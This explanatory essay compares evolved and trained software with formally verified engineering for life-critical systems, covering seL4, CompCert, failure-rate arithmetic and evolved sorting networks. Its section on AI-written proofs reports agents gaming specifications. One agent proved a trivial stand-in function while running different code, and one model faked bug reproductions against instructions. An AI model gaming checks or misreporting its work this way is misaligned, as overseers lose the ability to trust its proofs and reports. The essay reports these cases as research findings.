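# Evolved and Adaptive Systems versus Formally Verified Engineering in Life-Critical Use

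## The case for evolved software, and the terms of the dispute

Computers steer airliners, shut down nuclear reactors and keep trains apart. Engineers call such systems life-critical because their failure can directly kill people. Computer scientists have long disagreed about how to build them when the software is too large for anyone to understand as a whole. Some want to grow the software instead of writing it, and to let it repair and adjust itself as living things do. Others hold that lives should not depend on a program unless people can understand it and prove its essential parts correct. Both sides had published their arguments by the mid-1990s. Neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of writing line by line, have since made the question practical.

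Kevin Kelly argued in *Out of Control* (1994) that as people make their machines more complex, they have to make them more biological to manage them. He interviewed Danny Hillis, co-founder of Thinking Machines Corporation, whose computers ran thousands of simple processors at once. Hillis wanted to evolve the multimillion-line programs that fly airplanes. A population of candidate programs would try to steer a plane while tiny "parasite" programs tried to crash it, and engineers would spend their time making better parasites. He said he would rather fly on a plane running software evolved this way than software he had written himself.

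David Ackley, a researcher at Bellcore, the laboratory of the American regional telephone companies, goes further in *Out of Control*. He told Kelly that correctness is a property of small systems, and that when conditions change greatly people will value survivability instead. He expected a really complex program to use 99 per cent of its computing to monitor itself and keep itself running, and 1 per cent to connect calls. He thought this worthwhile if the program could respond to the unexpected.

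### The argument for evolved systems

The remarks of Hillis, Ackley and Kelly add up to an argument with four premises:

1. Beyond some size, people can neither design a program correctly nor prove it correct.
2. Selection under attack removes faults more thoroughly than engineers do.
3. The systems that come out of such selection cope with situations nobody foresaw.
4. People already trust their lives to animals whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

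If all four hold, engineers should evolve or train the largest life-critical systems, or let them adapt, and should not reject the result on the grounds that nobody can inspect it.

Hillis discussed the limits of design in his 1995 chapter *Close to the Singularity*. Engineers usually divide a large machine into components, agree on the interfaces and assign a team to build each component. This works as long as the machine can really be divided that way, and Hillis doubted that a brain can. He also admitted that even the designers of his own parallel computer, which had a few hundred billion active parts, did not really understand how the parts interacted. Kelly added an example from the telephone network, where by his account three faulty lines in a program of about two million caused a series of national outages.

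The case for selection rests on a simple procedure. The computer generates many random programs, scores each one on the task and keeps the best tenth. It makes new programs by exchanging pieces between the survivors, adds a few random changes, and repeats the process. Hillis reported that each generation took a few milliseconds, and that the result was a sorting program better than any he could have written, though he could not explain it. A small experiment by Ackley also seems to support selection. In a simulated world he had made with Michael Littman, he took highly evolved creatures and edited their genes by hand so that they could use resources they had missed. Each edited creature scored higher than any before it, but their numbers stayed low, and Ackley judged that the line would not last more than 300 generations.

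Ackley and Kelly expected the largest gain from evolved software to be in coping with the unforeseen. Designers can plan for the situations they list, but others keep arising in the real world. Selection in a hostile, changing environment favors whatever survives there, whether or not anyone thought of it beforehand. Kelly acknowledged that this would mean less precision, less control, and software that no human could troubleshoot.

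Hillis illustrated the last premise with a human pilot. He told people alarmed by the idea of a program nobody understands flying a plane that a pilot is just such a program, produced by a very similar process. He had much less confidence in the airplane, which very smart engineers had designed very precisely, than in the pilot. A guide dog is a cleaner test of whether people can reasonably trust what they cannot inspect, because it cannot explain its decisions afterwards as a pilot can.

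### Three meanings of "biological"

Hillis and Ackley recommended slightly different things, but the difference is easy to miss because they share a vocabulary. Biological-style engineering covers three practices, and an engineer can adopt any of them without the others.

One is to produce a program by evolution or training. Evolution produces a program through repeated variation and selection. Training uses an automatic procedure to fit the behaviour of a program, usually a neural network, to data or to a reward. The engineer can freeze either kind of program before anyone uses it. Hillis's flight software is easiest to picture this way, where the parasites are used on the ground and the plane carries a fixed program.

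Another practice is to build in redundancy and self-repair, with spare parts, several copies that vote, and routines that find and repair damage. This doesn't require evolution. For example, programmers can write every line of code for three flight computers in which two outvote a faulty third.

An engineer can also let a system keep adapting in service, changing its own parameters or structure while people depend on it. Ackley's telephone network was meant to have this feature and the other two. A neural network with fixed weights has only one of the three, its origin in training.

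The difference matters for the evidence because a test result for a frozen program still describes that program a year later, whereas a system that adapts in service may by then behave differently. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) likewise lists artificial intelligence and self-adaptation separately among the novel technologies that have made critical systems harder to assure. Looking back after 32 years in *Still Out of Control*, Kelly (2026) found nothing to retract beyond some typos and called neural networks the prime example of the bottom-up systems he had described. That remark concerns how such systems come into being and leaves open whether they should keep changing once lives depend on them.

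### The argument for understanding

The opposing case uses three technical terms. A failure rate per hour is the expected number of failures in one hour of operation. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a model of a system meets its specification.

Aviation requires very low failure rates. The most frequently quoted figure, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) in civil transport airplanes, although the official requirement excludes software faults. This figure is less extreme than it looks. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years,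 from just one of the many critical systems on board. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the term "ultrareliability" for any failure rate below one per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

The argument begins with the point that such rates are too low to demonstrate by testing. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA's Langley Research Center, point out that establishing a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes more than 10⁸ hours of testing, which is over 11,000 years for a single copy of the system.

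Confidence must therefore come from somewhere else, and the next premise is that only insight into the system's structure can supply it. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a thousand hours of testing can justify belief in a median time to failure of a million hours only for someone who essentially believed it before the test. In other branches of engineering, such prior confidence comes from a theory that predicts how the design will behave, small departures from a trusted predecessor, and parts that interact in simple ways. Johnson and Butler conclude in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system for it, and reliability analysis only if few components interact. In *Formal Methods for Life-Critical Software*, Butler and Johnson hold that life-critical applications demand rigorous formal verification. Littlewood and Strigini are less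 hopeful, because they think no existing method, including proof, can demonstrate such low failure rates in complex software. On their account, insight is necessary but may not be enough.

Both camps accept the last premise, that evolved systems do not offer this insight. Kelly predicted that nobody would understand the evolved aviation software. Lamport (2003), in *The Future of Computing*, a talk subtitled "Logic or Biology", draws the opposite conclusion from this: "We can't make our software dependable if we don't understand it."

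Lamport had three further objections to letting software evolve. Evolution in nature took millions of years, its products are just good enough to survive, as auto-immune diseases show, and species often die out when their surroundings change quickly. Hillis had in effect answered the first objection eight years earlier by noting that a computer can run the equivalent of millions of years of evolution in minutes or hours. The other two conflict directly with Ackley's view. Ackley proposed survivability as the successor to correctness, whereas Lamport thought bare survival too low an aim for software. He also did not accept that living things respond to sudden change well enough to serve as a model.

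An exchange in Kelly's own book is also awkward for his argument. A student asked the theorist Stuart Kauffman how to evolve a system away from outcomes that nobody wants, and Kauffman answered that you can't. Kelly thought the list of unacceptable outcomes was often too long to be practical, but that list is a large part of the specification for a life-critical system.

Lamport concedes more than his subtitle suggests. He considered proof economically feasible in only a small number of applications, mainly fairly small programs with life-critical functions, and he did not propose to prove million-line programs correct. Both sides therefore accept that very large programs had become impractical to prove. Hillis would still build them without understanding how they work, while Lamport would remove whatever complexity he could to keep systems understandable. Their dispute rests on the factual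 question of whether surviving determined attackers can be strong enough evidence that a program nobody understands meets the failure rates aviation demands.

*Understanding* (2026) cites a joint initiative of American agencies, including the NSA and the defence research agency DARPA, which identified a "software understanding gap". According to the initiative, investment in producing software has for decades outstripped investment in understanding it, and operators cannot verify the safety of systems they depend on. The paper warns that collecting evidence about a system is not the same as understanding it.

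Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, takes a position between Ackley's and Lamport's. She argues that most software need only be good enough for its purpose, because handling a failure often costs less than preventing it. But the confidence people require should rise with the consequences of failure, and also with the degree of automation, since a human observer becomes less likely to notice a developing problem and step in. She adds that the output of generative AI rests on statistical prediction, so any assurance about it can only be probabilistic. Her account is consistent with Ackley's dictum for most software, but it sets a much higher threshold where a failure can kill.

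### Reliability, robustness, predictability and determinism

Much of the dispute is about terms for good behaviour that are easy to confuse. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep behaving acceptably when parts fail or conditions differ from those foreseen. Predictability is how far someone can say in advance what a system will do. A system is deterministic if the same inputs, from the same starting state, always produce the same outputs.

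A system can easily have one of these properties without another. A pump controller that runs for ten years and then stops the first time a sensor sticks was reliable under the conditions its makers expected, but it was not robust. A calendar program that crashes every 29 February is unreliable, even though it is deterministic and predictable.

A trained network with fixed weights can be deterministic yet unpredictable, returning the same answer every time it receives the same picture even though nobody may be able to say what it will return for a new picture without running it. A sorting program that chooses at random which items to compare is unpredictable in its steps but reliable in its outcome, since the list comes out in order every time.

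It may seem odd that a deterministic program should have a failure rate at all. Its faults sit in the code from the first day, and strictly speaking, as Butler and Finelli remark, software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Chance comes in from outside. Inputs arrive in an order that nobody controls, and now and then one of them hits a fault. If each input has a constant probability *p* of doing so, and the system handles *K* inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

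P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second, and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, needs a *p* below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or fewer than three failures in a million billion inputs. The value of *p* also depends on where the program runs, because different environments supply different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another.

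## What a formal proof guarantees, and how far it scales

If a program has no faults, no input can trigger one, so the *p* in the failure formula is zero however long the program runs. Formal verification tries to prove the absence of faults for all inputs at once, including those no tester would have thought of. But a proof is about a mathematical model of the program and a written specification, and somebody has to produce the proof. The first premise of the argument for evolved systems is that people cannot produce such proofs for programs beyond a certain size. Testing that premise requires knowing what a proof covers when the program runs and how the effort of proving grows with the program's size.

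### From specification to machine check

A midpoint calculation is small enough to verify in full. Suppose a program looks up a name in an alphabetical list. It checks the entry halfway between two positions, *low* and *high*, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. The programmer computes the halfway position as

m = (low + high) / 2

where the division drops any remainder.

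Verification starts with the specification. Its precondition states what is assumed about the program's inputs, and its postcondition states what must be true when the program finishes. Here the precondition is 0 ≤ low ≤ high, and the postcondition is low ≤ m ≤ high.

The next step is to define mathematically what the program's symbols mean, because nobody can prove anything about the program without those definitions. The natural choice is to treat low, high and m as whole numbers and the plus sign as ordinary addition.

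The proof starts from the fact that low is no larger than high. The sum low + high therefore lies between 2 × low and 2 × high, so half the sum lies between low and high. Dropping any remainder rounds that half down to a whole number, m. Because low is also a whole number, rounding down cannot take m below it.

Finally, a program called a proof checker accepts the argument only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. People easily overlook a case in a proof of thousands of lines, so the check matters much more there than in a proof of three sentences.

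All four steps succeed here, but the program can still fail. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, and the largest value that fits is 2,147,483,647. If low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 2,000,000,000, their sum is too large, and on a typical machine it wraps round to −794,967,296. The program then computes a midpoint of −397,483,648, which is not a position in any list. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes ordinary addition, in which sums never wrap round.

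With a model that includes 32-bit addition, the proof must also show that every intermediate result fits, and for the original line it cannot. The programmer can repair the line by writing

m = low + (high − low) / 2

Under the precondition, high − low lies between 0 and high, so it fits. Adding half of it to low gives a number between low and high, which also fits. The proof needs the precondition because if low were −2,000,000,000 and high were 2,000,000,000, the subtraction would overflow and the repaired line would fail too.

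Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Software is Infrastructure*. They wrote practically the same definition of the factorial function in two programming languages, Haskell and OCaml, and used each to compute the factorial of 30. Haskell returned the correct 33-digit number, but OCaml returned an incorrect 18-digit number because its ordinary integers have a fixed size.

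Programmers rarely write such proofs by hand. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a modern verifier works. The programmer annotates each function with its precondition and postcondition. The verifier works out which logical statements must be true for the function to meet these conditions, and passes those statements to an automatic solver. The programmer still has to supply hints, such as loop invariants, statements that remain true each time the program goes round a loop. In the paper's example, a function that adds an item to the end of a list takes 16 lines of program and 34 lines of hints.

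### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can disrupt every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as much code as possible out of it, including the device drivers. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code always follows its specification.

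The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification, which the team generated automatically from a prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code, which the team wrote by hand for speed, is the version that runs. For each neighbouring pair, the team proved refinement, meaning that the more detailed description allows no behaviour that the more abstract one rules out. This implies, among other things, that the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

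The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and runs to 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of C covered. NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre that ran the project, put the total effort at 25 person-years, including 12 for the kernel proof and 10 for general frameworks for such proofs. NICTA itself forecast that a second project of this kind would need 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 for traditional engineering.

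By NICTA's count, testing found 16 errors, and verification then found 160 more in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because the team spent only about two months on debugging and testing. The number of errors in the specification is more worrying, since specialists had written it with a proof in mind. Attempting a proof reveals such errors when the specification contradicts itself or the code, but the proof still succeeds if the specification and the code contain the same mistake.

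The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor, and a faulty one can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. Researchers have since closed this gap in two ways. The seL4 team extended its proof from the C code down to the binary program, as Enyedi (2026) recounts in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, and kept the proof up to date through nearly a decade of changes. The CompCert project instead verified a compiler, proving that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program prescribes. The proof also had a practical benefit at Airbus, where the compiler cut the worst-case running time of some software by 12 per cent, according to Bernardi and colleagues.

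CompCert also allows an unusually direct test of what proof achieves, because outside researchers have checked it and ordinary compilers with the same tool. Csmith, from the University of Utah, generates random C programs. Its developers ran each one through several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every ordinary compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

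The wrong-code errors that outside testers found in CompCert all came from outside the proven part. Some were in a section of the compiler that the proof did not yet cover, and others arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a 16-bit limit on the number one instruction can hold. After the CompCert developers fixed these errors, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more. This is better evidence for proof than the seL4 bug counts, because the testers were independent and treated all the compilers alike.

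### Where the guarantee ends

A system with a correct proof can still fail for three reasons. The specification may be wrong or incomplete, the model of the hardware or environment may be false, or the tools or the unverified code around the proven part may have faults.

The midpoint example already has an incomplete specification. A program that always returns *low* satisfies low ≤ m ≤ high and is easy to prove correct, but a search that used it would find the name by going through the list one entry at a time. The gaps are harder to see in a distributed system, in which several computers cooperate over a network. The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of a promise to carry out each request at most once. If the specification leaves out that promise, it allows the system to act twice when a reply gets lost and the sender tries again, which would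 be serious if the request were for a dose of medicine.

A wrong specification can cost lives, as a case described by Bernardi and colleagues shows. In 2018 the British health secretary said that a computer failure had stopped women from being invited to their final routine breast-cancer screening. The estimate at the time was that 135 to 270 women may have had their lives shortened. The final report traced the problem to a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed age and how the computer system defined it. Even if engineers had proved that the system followed its own definition of age, the women would not have been invited.

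The second weak point is the model of the hardware or the environment. Klein and colleagues state that they assumed the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. If cosmic radiation flips a bit in memory, the machine no longer behaves like the one in the proof.

Engineers can include such events in the model if they think of them. Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues (2017), in *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls*, did this at Sandia National Laboratories, which work on American nuclear weapons. They generated simulated circuits at random, selected those that added two one-bit numbers correctly, and studied two of them, each with 20 logic elements. They then used a model checker, a program that searches all the states a model can reach, to examine what happened if any single bit flipped. In the circuit with more connections, an error at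 any of the 20 time steps could spoil the result. The sparser circuit was vulnerable only in the last five steps and corrected earlier errors. So a proof can cover hardware faults, even in circuits that nobody designed by hand, if the circuits are this small. It does not cover kinds of fault that the engineers left out of the model.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence on unverified tools and interfaces. The study reviewed and tested three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs. Many were serious, and their effects included crashed servers and wrong answers to users.

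*Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), a thread on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, quotes the finding that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim", a layer of unverified code that connects the proven program to the operating system and the network. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months for errors in the protocols themselves, which the proofs did cover, and found none. They did find protocol errors among the known bugs in unverified distributed systems.

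Jones (2017) rightly objected in the same thread that this is the wrong comparison. Proof is expensive, so a fair comparison would measure which method gives the most reliable software for the same money, and the study does not do this. Still, the Csmith study and the study by Fonseca and colleagues both found faults around the proven part and none inside it, even though they examined very different software. An engineer who has a proof should therefore focus testing on the specification and the interfaces.

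### How the cost of proof grows with size

Hillis and Lamport agreed that million-line programs were impractical to prove. The seL4 kernel proof took 12 person-years for 7,500 lines. At that rate, a million lines would take 1,600 person-years, and more if effort grew faster than program size. Enyedi accepts that proof works for small critical components but calls it economically infeasible for the vast majority of present-day software modules.

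Whether proof effort grows in proportion to a program's size depends on how the program is built. A large proof divides into proofs about individual functions. Once someone has proved that a function meets its postcondition, anyone who uses the function can rely on the postcondition and ignore the code inside. If every property of a program could be proved one function at a time like this, doubling the number of functions would roughly double the proof effort.

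Shared data breaks this pattern. Klein and colleagues give the example of a kernel's queue of waiting tasks, stored as a list in which each entry points to its neighbours. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that must always hold, which in this case is that all these pointers match. Checking only the functions that manage the queue isn't enough, because any other function that changes a pointer might accidentally damage the list. About 80 per cent of the properties they proved concerned preserving invariants.

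In a program with 100 functions and 10 global invariants, the team may have to prove that every function preserves every invariant, which takes 1,000 proofs. If both numbers double, it takes 4,000. But if the designers arrange the data so that only ten functions can touch what any one invariant describes, the first program needs 100 proofs instead of 1,000, and the larger one needs 200 instead of 4,000.

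The seL4 team made many choices of this kind. It left memory allocation decisions to programs outside the kernel, so that the proof had to cover only the allocation mechanism. Those programs still matter for safety, but engineers can verify them separately and build on what the kernel proof guarantees. The team also restricted the proof to a single processor and kept interrupts switched off most of the time, because proofs about activities running at the same time are much harder. Two activities of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three in more than five trillion.

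Size alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a program can be verified. A ten-thousand-line program in which every part can affect every other may be harder to verify than a much larger one made of well-separated parts. This supports Johnson and Butler's view that engineers have to design a system for verification from the start. That advice doesn't help much with an existing program of a million tangled lines. The first premise was largely true of such programs in the 1990s, but it was about what human labour can achieve, and AI systems can now do part of that labour.

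### What AI-written proofs change

Verification still takes a lot of expert labour. Fan and colleagues report that Amazon needed four expert person-years to verify the authorization engine of its cloud service. When they had language models supply the missing annotations for 303 C functions, the verifier accepted the result for only 31.4 per cent. Most of the errors came from unfamiliarity with this particular verifier, not from faulty reasoning in general. The best model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025.

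AI agents that can run the proof checker themselves and react to its messages do much better. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) recast 43 software projects, 30 of them ordinary Python libraries, in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, with 2,705 specifications in total. The paper's example is a small bank ledger, where one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. Each agent had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met all the specifications. A project counted as solved only if every specification was proven.

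| Model | Projects fully solved (of 43) | Total cost | Cost per solved project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 | $2,865 | $106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | $1,983 | $248 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | $928 | $464 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | $633 | $317 |

The cost figures are rough, since Ye and colleagues had to estimate more than half of the spending, but a hundred dollars is still far less than the cost of person-years of expert work. However, the projects were small. The strongest agent typically wrote about 65 lines of program and 1,000 lines of proof, so proofs are still many times longer than programs. The benchmark also leaves out most software that runs several activities at once. People spent several hours to a few days preparing each project, much of it reviewing the specifications.

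The failures fit the explanation of why proof takes so much work. Ten projects were too hard for every agent, both in this test and in an easier one that supplied the code. One was a "piggy bank" blockchain contract with 23 specifications. Every agent proved the same 17 and failed on the other six. The 17 each concern a single call to the contract, such as the requirement that only the owner can break the bank open. The six concern every state the system can reach, so proving them requires an invariant that no single call establishes.

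Vero also tested the specifications themselves by letting agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it. Ye and colleagues used these proofs to find 38 defective specifications in nine projects, all missed by human reviewers, and corrected them before the final test. In one project, a specification required the program to accept the character "=" as padding, while another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". Of the 38 specifications, 17 omitted a condition, such as a requirement that two lists have the same length. This audit can catch a specification that conflicts with another specification or with the reference program, but not one that is consistent with both and asks for the wrong thing.

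The agents also exploited gaps in the specifications. One project contained an efficient method for assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Three of the four agents replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment, because that is much easier to prove correct. The replacement met all the specifications because they did not cover speed. With 20 workers and 20 jobs, it would have to try more than two billion billion assignments. Slowness like this would make a flight controller fail, because its answers would arrive too late.

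Another incident is more worrying for anyone relying on AI-written proofs. While developing the benchmark, Ye and colleagues received an agent's solution to a route-finding problem. For the proof, the agent had defined its function as whatever answer the specification demanded, which made the proof trivial. It had then attached an ordinary route-finding program to compute the answers. The outputs matched the reference on all 20,440 test cases and the proof checker accepted the proof, but the proof did not apply to the code that ran. The benchmark now rejects this trick. Anyone who accepts proofs from an AI system has to check what has been proved as well as whether the proof is valid.

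A second project had a more modest aim, which was to find bugs in large programs already in use. In *Specula* (2026), Cheng, Su and colleagues had AI agents read a system's code, write a simplified formal model of it, and state invariants the system should preserve. A model checker then searched the model's states for violations, and the agents tried to reproduce each one in the real code. With Claude Opus 4.8, the method found 249 bugs in 48 systems, including the MongoDB database, and 207 of them were new. Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68. One was a deadlock, at least five years old, in a library of the widely used GCC compiler, where two paths for waking a waiting task did not match.

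A typical check took less than four hours and cost $57. Cheng and colleagues had earlier needed months to write such specifications by hand. The results depended heavily on the model. On five of the systems, Opus 4.8 found 62 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 10 of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 found none. Sonnet 4.6 also faked the reproduction of six supposed bugs by putting the running system into a state it could not have reached by itself, which the model had been instructed not to do.

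Specula finds faults but does not prove their absence. The model checker usually searches only to a limited depth, and the agents may have left something important out of the model or the invariants, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. But it makes this kind of analysis practical for large systems, few of which received it before.

Both projects tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since, so current agents can probably prove more than these figures suggest. Nobody has yet shown that they can verify a life-critical program of a million lines, but it would be rash to base an argument on the assumption that they never will. As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove makes up more of the remaining work.

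### Tasks without a specification

For some tasks, nobody can write the specification. Suppose a car has to brake for pedestrians. Its camera records each picture as a grid of numbers, and a specification would have to state for which grids the program must report a pedestrian. People recognise pedestrians easily, but they cannot define a pedestrian in terms of those numbers. The definition would have to include a child in a carnival costume and a man half hidden behind a van, but exclude a woman on an advertising poster.

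A specification about the street, such as "Report a pedestrian whenever one is in front of the car", is clear enough to a human reader, but the program receives only the camera's picture. To prove that the program meets this specification, engineers would need a mathematical model of how every possible pedestrian looks to the camera in every kind of light and weather. A rule precise enough to settle all these cases would itself be a pedestrian detector, and engineers would have to check whether it was correct.

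This difficulty doesn't depend on the number of lines, since a detector with a thousand adjustable numbers lacks a specification just as much as one with a billion. Armstrong and colleagues consider formal methods ideal for the opposite kind of task. The controls they work on do something simple but have to meet many strict requirements about what must always or never happen. The brakes of the same car fit that description. Engineers can state, and perhaps prove, that the car never releases its brakes while the detector reports an obstacle within stopping distance.

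They can also prove narrower facts about the detector, for instance that slightly brightening a particular picture does not change its answer, though that answer may be wrong. The first premise's conclusion about recognition is therefore right, but its reason is wrong. People cannot prove such a program correct because they cannot say precisely what "correct" means. Instead, they count how often the program agrees with the labels people have given to a large collection of pictures.

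## What surviving selection shows about an evolved or trained program

A labelled collection of pictures tests a program only on cases somebody happened to collect. Hillis wanted the test cases to evolve too, so that they would keep exposing the program's remaining errors. His experience with this method is largely the basis for the second premise of the argument for evolved systems, that selection under attack removes faults more thoroughly than engineers do. He tried the method on a problem small enough for anyone to check the result before he proposed it for aeroplanes.

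### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each comparison names two positions, and if the numbers in them are in the wrong order, the network swaps them. Comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again will sort any three numbers. Sorting longer lists with as few comparisons as possible is hard. As Hillis (1990) recounts in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Bose and Nelson needed 65 comparisons for 16 numbers in 1962 and conjectured that nobody could do better. Two years later the best network had 63. In 1969 Shapiro found one with 62, and Green then found one with 60.

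Hillis stored each candidate network as 60 slots with two comparisons in each, much as an animal carries two copies of each gene. The network made one comparison if the two copies in a slot agreed and both if they differed, so a candidate had between 60 and 120 comparisons and became shorter as more of its slots came to agree. Most of the shortest known networks begin with the same 32 comparisons, so Hillis gave these to every candidate at the start and filled only the other slots at random. People had therefore supplied more than half of a 60-comparison design, although the popular account in *Out of Control* describes every program as starting as a random sequence of instructions.

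The computer held 65,536 networks on a grid. In each generation, it tested every network on a random sample of lists and scored it by the share it sorted correctly. The better half then bred with their neighbours by swapping segments of their comparison sequences, with occasional random mutations. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons, no fewer than the 1962 design.

Hillis saw two reasons for this. Once a fairly good design had spread, almost any change made it worse before it could get better, so progress stopped. The tests had also become too easy, because after a few generations nearly every surviving network passed most of them.

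He then let the tests evolve on the same grid. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at its location failed to sort. If a flawed design became common, parasites that exposed the flaw became common too, so the design could not stay common for long. Each network also needed only a few tests per generation, because the tests now targeted weaknesses. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons, which improved on 65 but was still one more than Green had needed.

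Later researchers did better with evolution. *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks* reports networks for larger numbers of inputs that improve on designs published over half a century. Its method first uses the problem's symmetry to divide it into easier parts, so people contributed some of the insight here too.

However, engineers who spend their time making better parasites, as Hillis hoped they would, cannot simply make them more destructive. If every network fails every test, all the networks get the same score and selection cannot favor any of them, a problem researchers call disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) suggests that making the parasites less virulent can help sorting networks evolve.

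### Checking an evolved network completely

A sorting network that has survived its parasites could still fail on a list that no parasite contained. Testing the network on every possible list of zeros and ones can rule this out. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts all of those lists correctly will also sort every list of numbers correctly.

A sorting network that fails on even one list also fails on some list of zeros and ones. Suppose a network leaves a 9 ahead of a 4 in its output, and we run it again on the same list with every number that is 9 or more replaced by 1 and every smaller number replaced by 0. Each comparison moves the replacements just as it moved the original numbers, because a larger number never has a smaller replacement. Where two replacements are equal, it makes no difference whether the network exchanges them. The output therefore has a 1 where the 9 was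 and a 0 behind it where the 4 was, which is the wrong order.

Sixteen positions allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such lists, whereas 16 different numbers can be ordered in nearly 21 trillion ways. A modern computer can test the network on all 65,536 lists in a fraction of a second. If the network sorts them all, that test and the argument above together prove it correct. Hillis pointed out that this exhaustive test was possible, but his paper does not report a result for the 61-comparison network.

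The proof is equally valid whether the network came from a person, a computer, or a lucky guess. How engineers make a program and how they establish that it is correct are separate questions. An evolved program can therefore be verified, although both sides of the dispute tend to assume that evolved programs are unverified.

This also complicates Lamport's claim that people cannot make software dependable if they do not understand it. Hillis could not explain his evolved sorting programs, although he said in Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer* (2016) that he could see every line of them. People can rely on a network that has passed all 65,536 tests without an explanation of how it works. But somebody has to understand sorting networks in general well enough to know that those tests are sufficient. Lamport's claim holds up better if it means that people must understand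 why the evidence is conclusive, which may or may not require understanding how the program works.

Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Each extra input to a sorting network doubles the number of lists to test. A 32-input network needs about 4.3 billion tests, which is manageable, but a 64-input network would need 585 years at a billion tests per second. A flight controller that reads only two 32-bit sensor values has as many possible inputs at any moment as the 64-input network has lists to test. Its response may also depend on earlier readings, and no zero-one principle reduces the number of cases.

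### Selection for the test

For most programs, the tests are a small sample of what can happen, and selection adapts the program to that sample. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex demonstrated this in 1996 with an evolved circuit. He used a chip that can be rewired by loading a string of bits, and evolved a configuration for 100 of its logic cells. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, without a clock to time them. This is hard because the cells switch within billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second per cycle. After several thousand generations, the output stayed high for one tone and low for the other.

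Thompson had tested every candidate on the real chip instead of in a simulation, and the winning circuit depended on that particular piece of silicon. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them at a constant value. It also performed worse when he loaded the same design into another area of the chip, and it needed further evolution to recover. It worked properly only over a range of about ten degrees Celsius, which matched the temperatures during the experiment.

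The circuit performed excellently on the test Thompson had set. That test never required it to work on another chip or at a lower temperature, so selection did not favour designs that could. Thompson later scored candidates on several chips at different temperatures, and evolution then produced circuits that tolerated those differences. The method can produce robust designs, but they are robust only to variations that somebody thought to include in the test.

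A program can survive selection because the test is faulty. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from the 1990s, when Robert Feldt tried to evolve programs that would stop a landing plane with a cable while keeping the force on the plane low. Programs with near-perfect scores appeared suspiciously soon. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed in the simulation, which then recorded a force of almost zero. On a real runway, the best-scoring program would have destroyed the plane and killed the pilot.

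In another example, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, and one repaired version returned an empty list every time. The test checked only that nothing in the output was out of order, and an empty list always passes. Hillis's networks could not have failed this way. They can only exchange numbers, so their output is always the original list in some order. He had excluded this kind of failure before selection began by choosing what could evolve.

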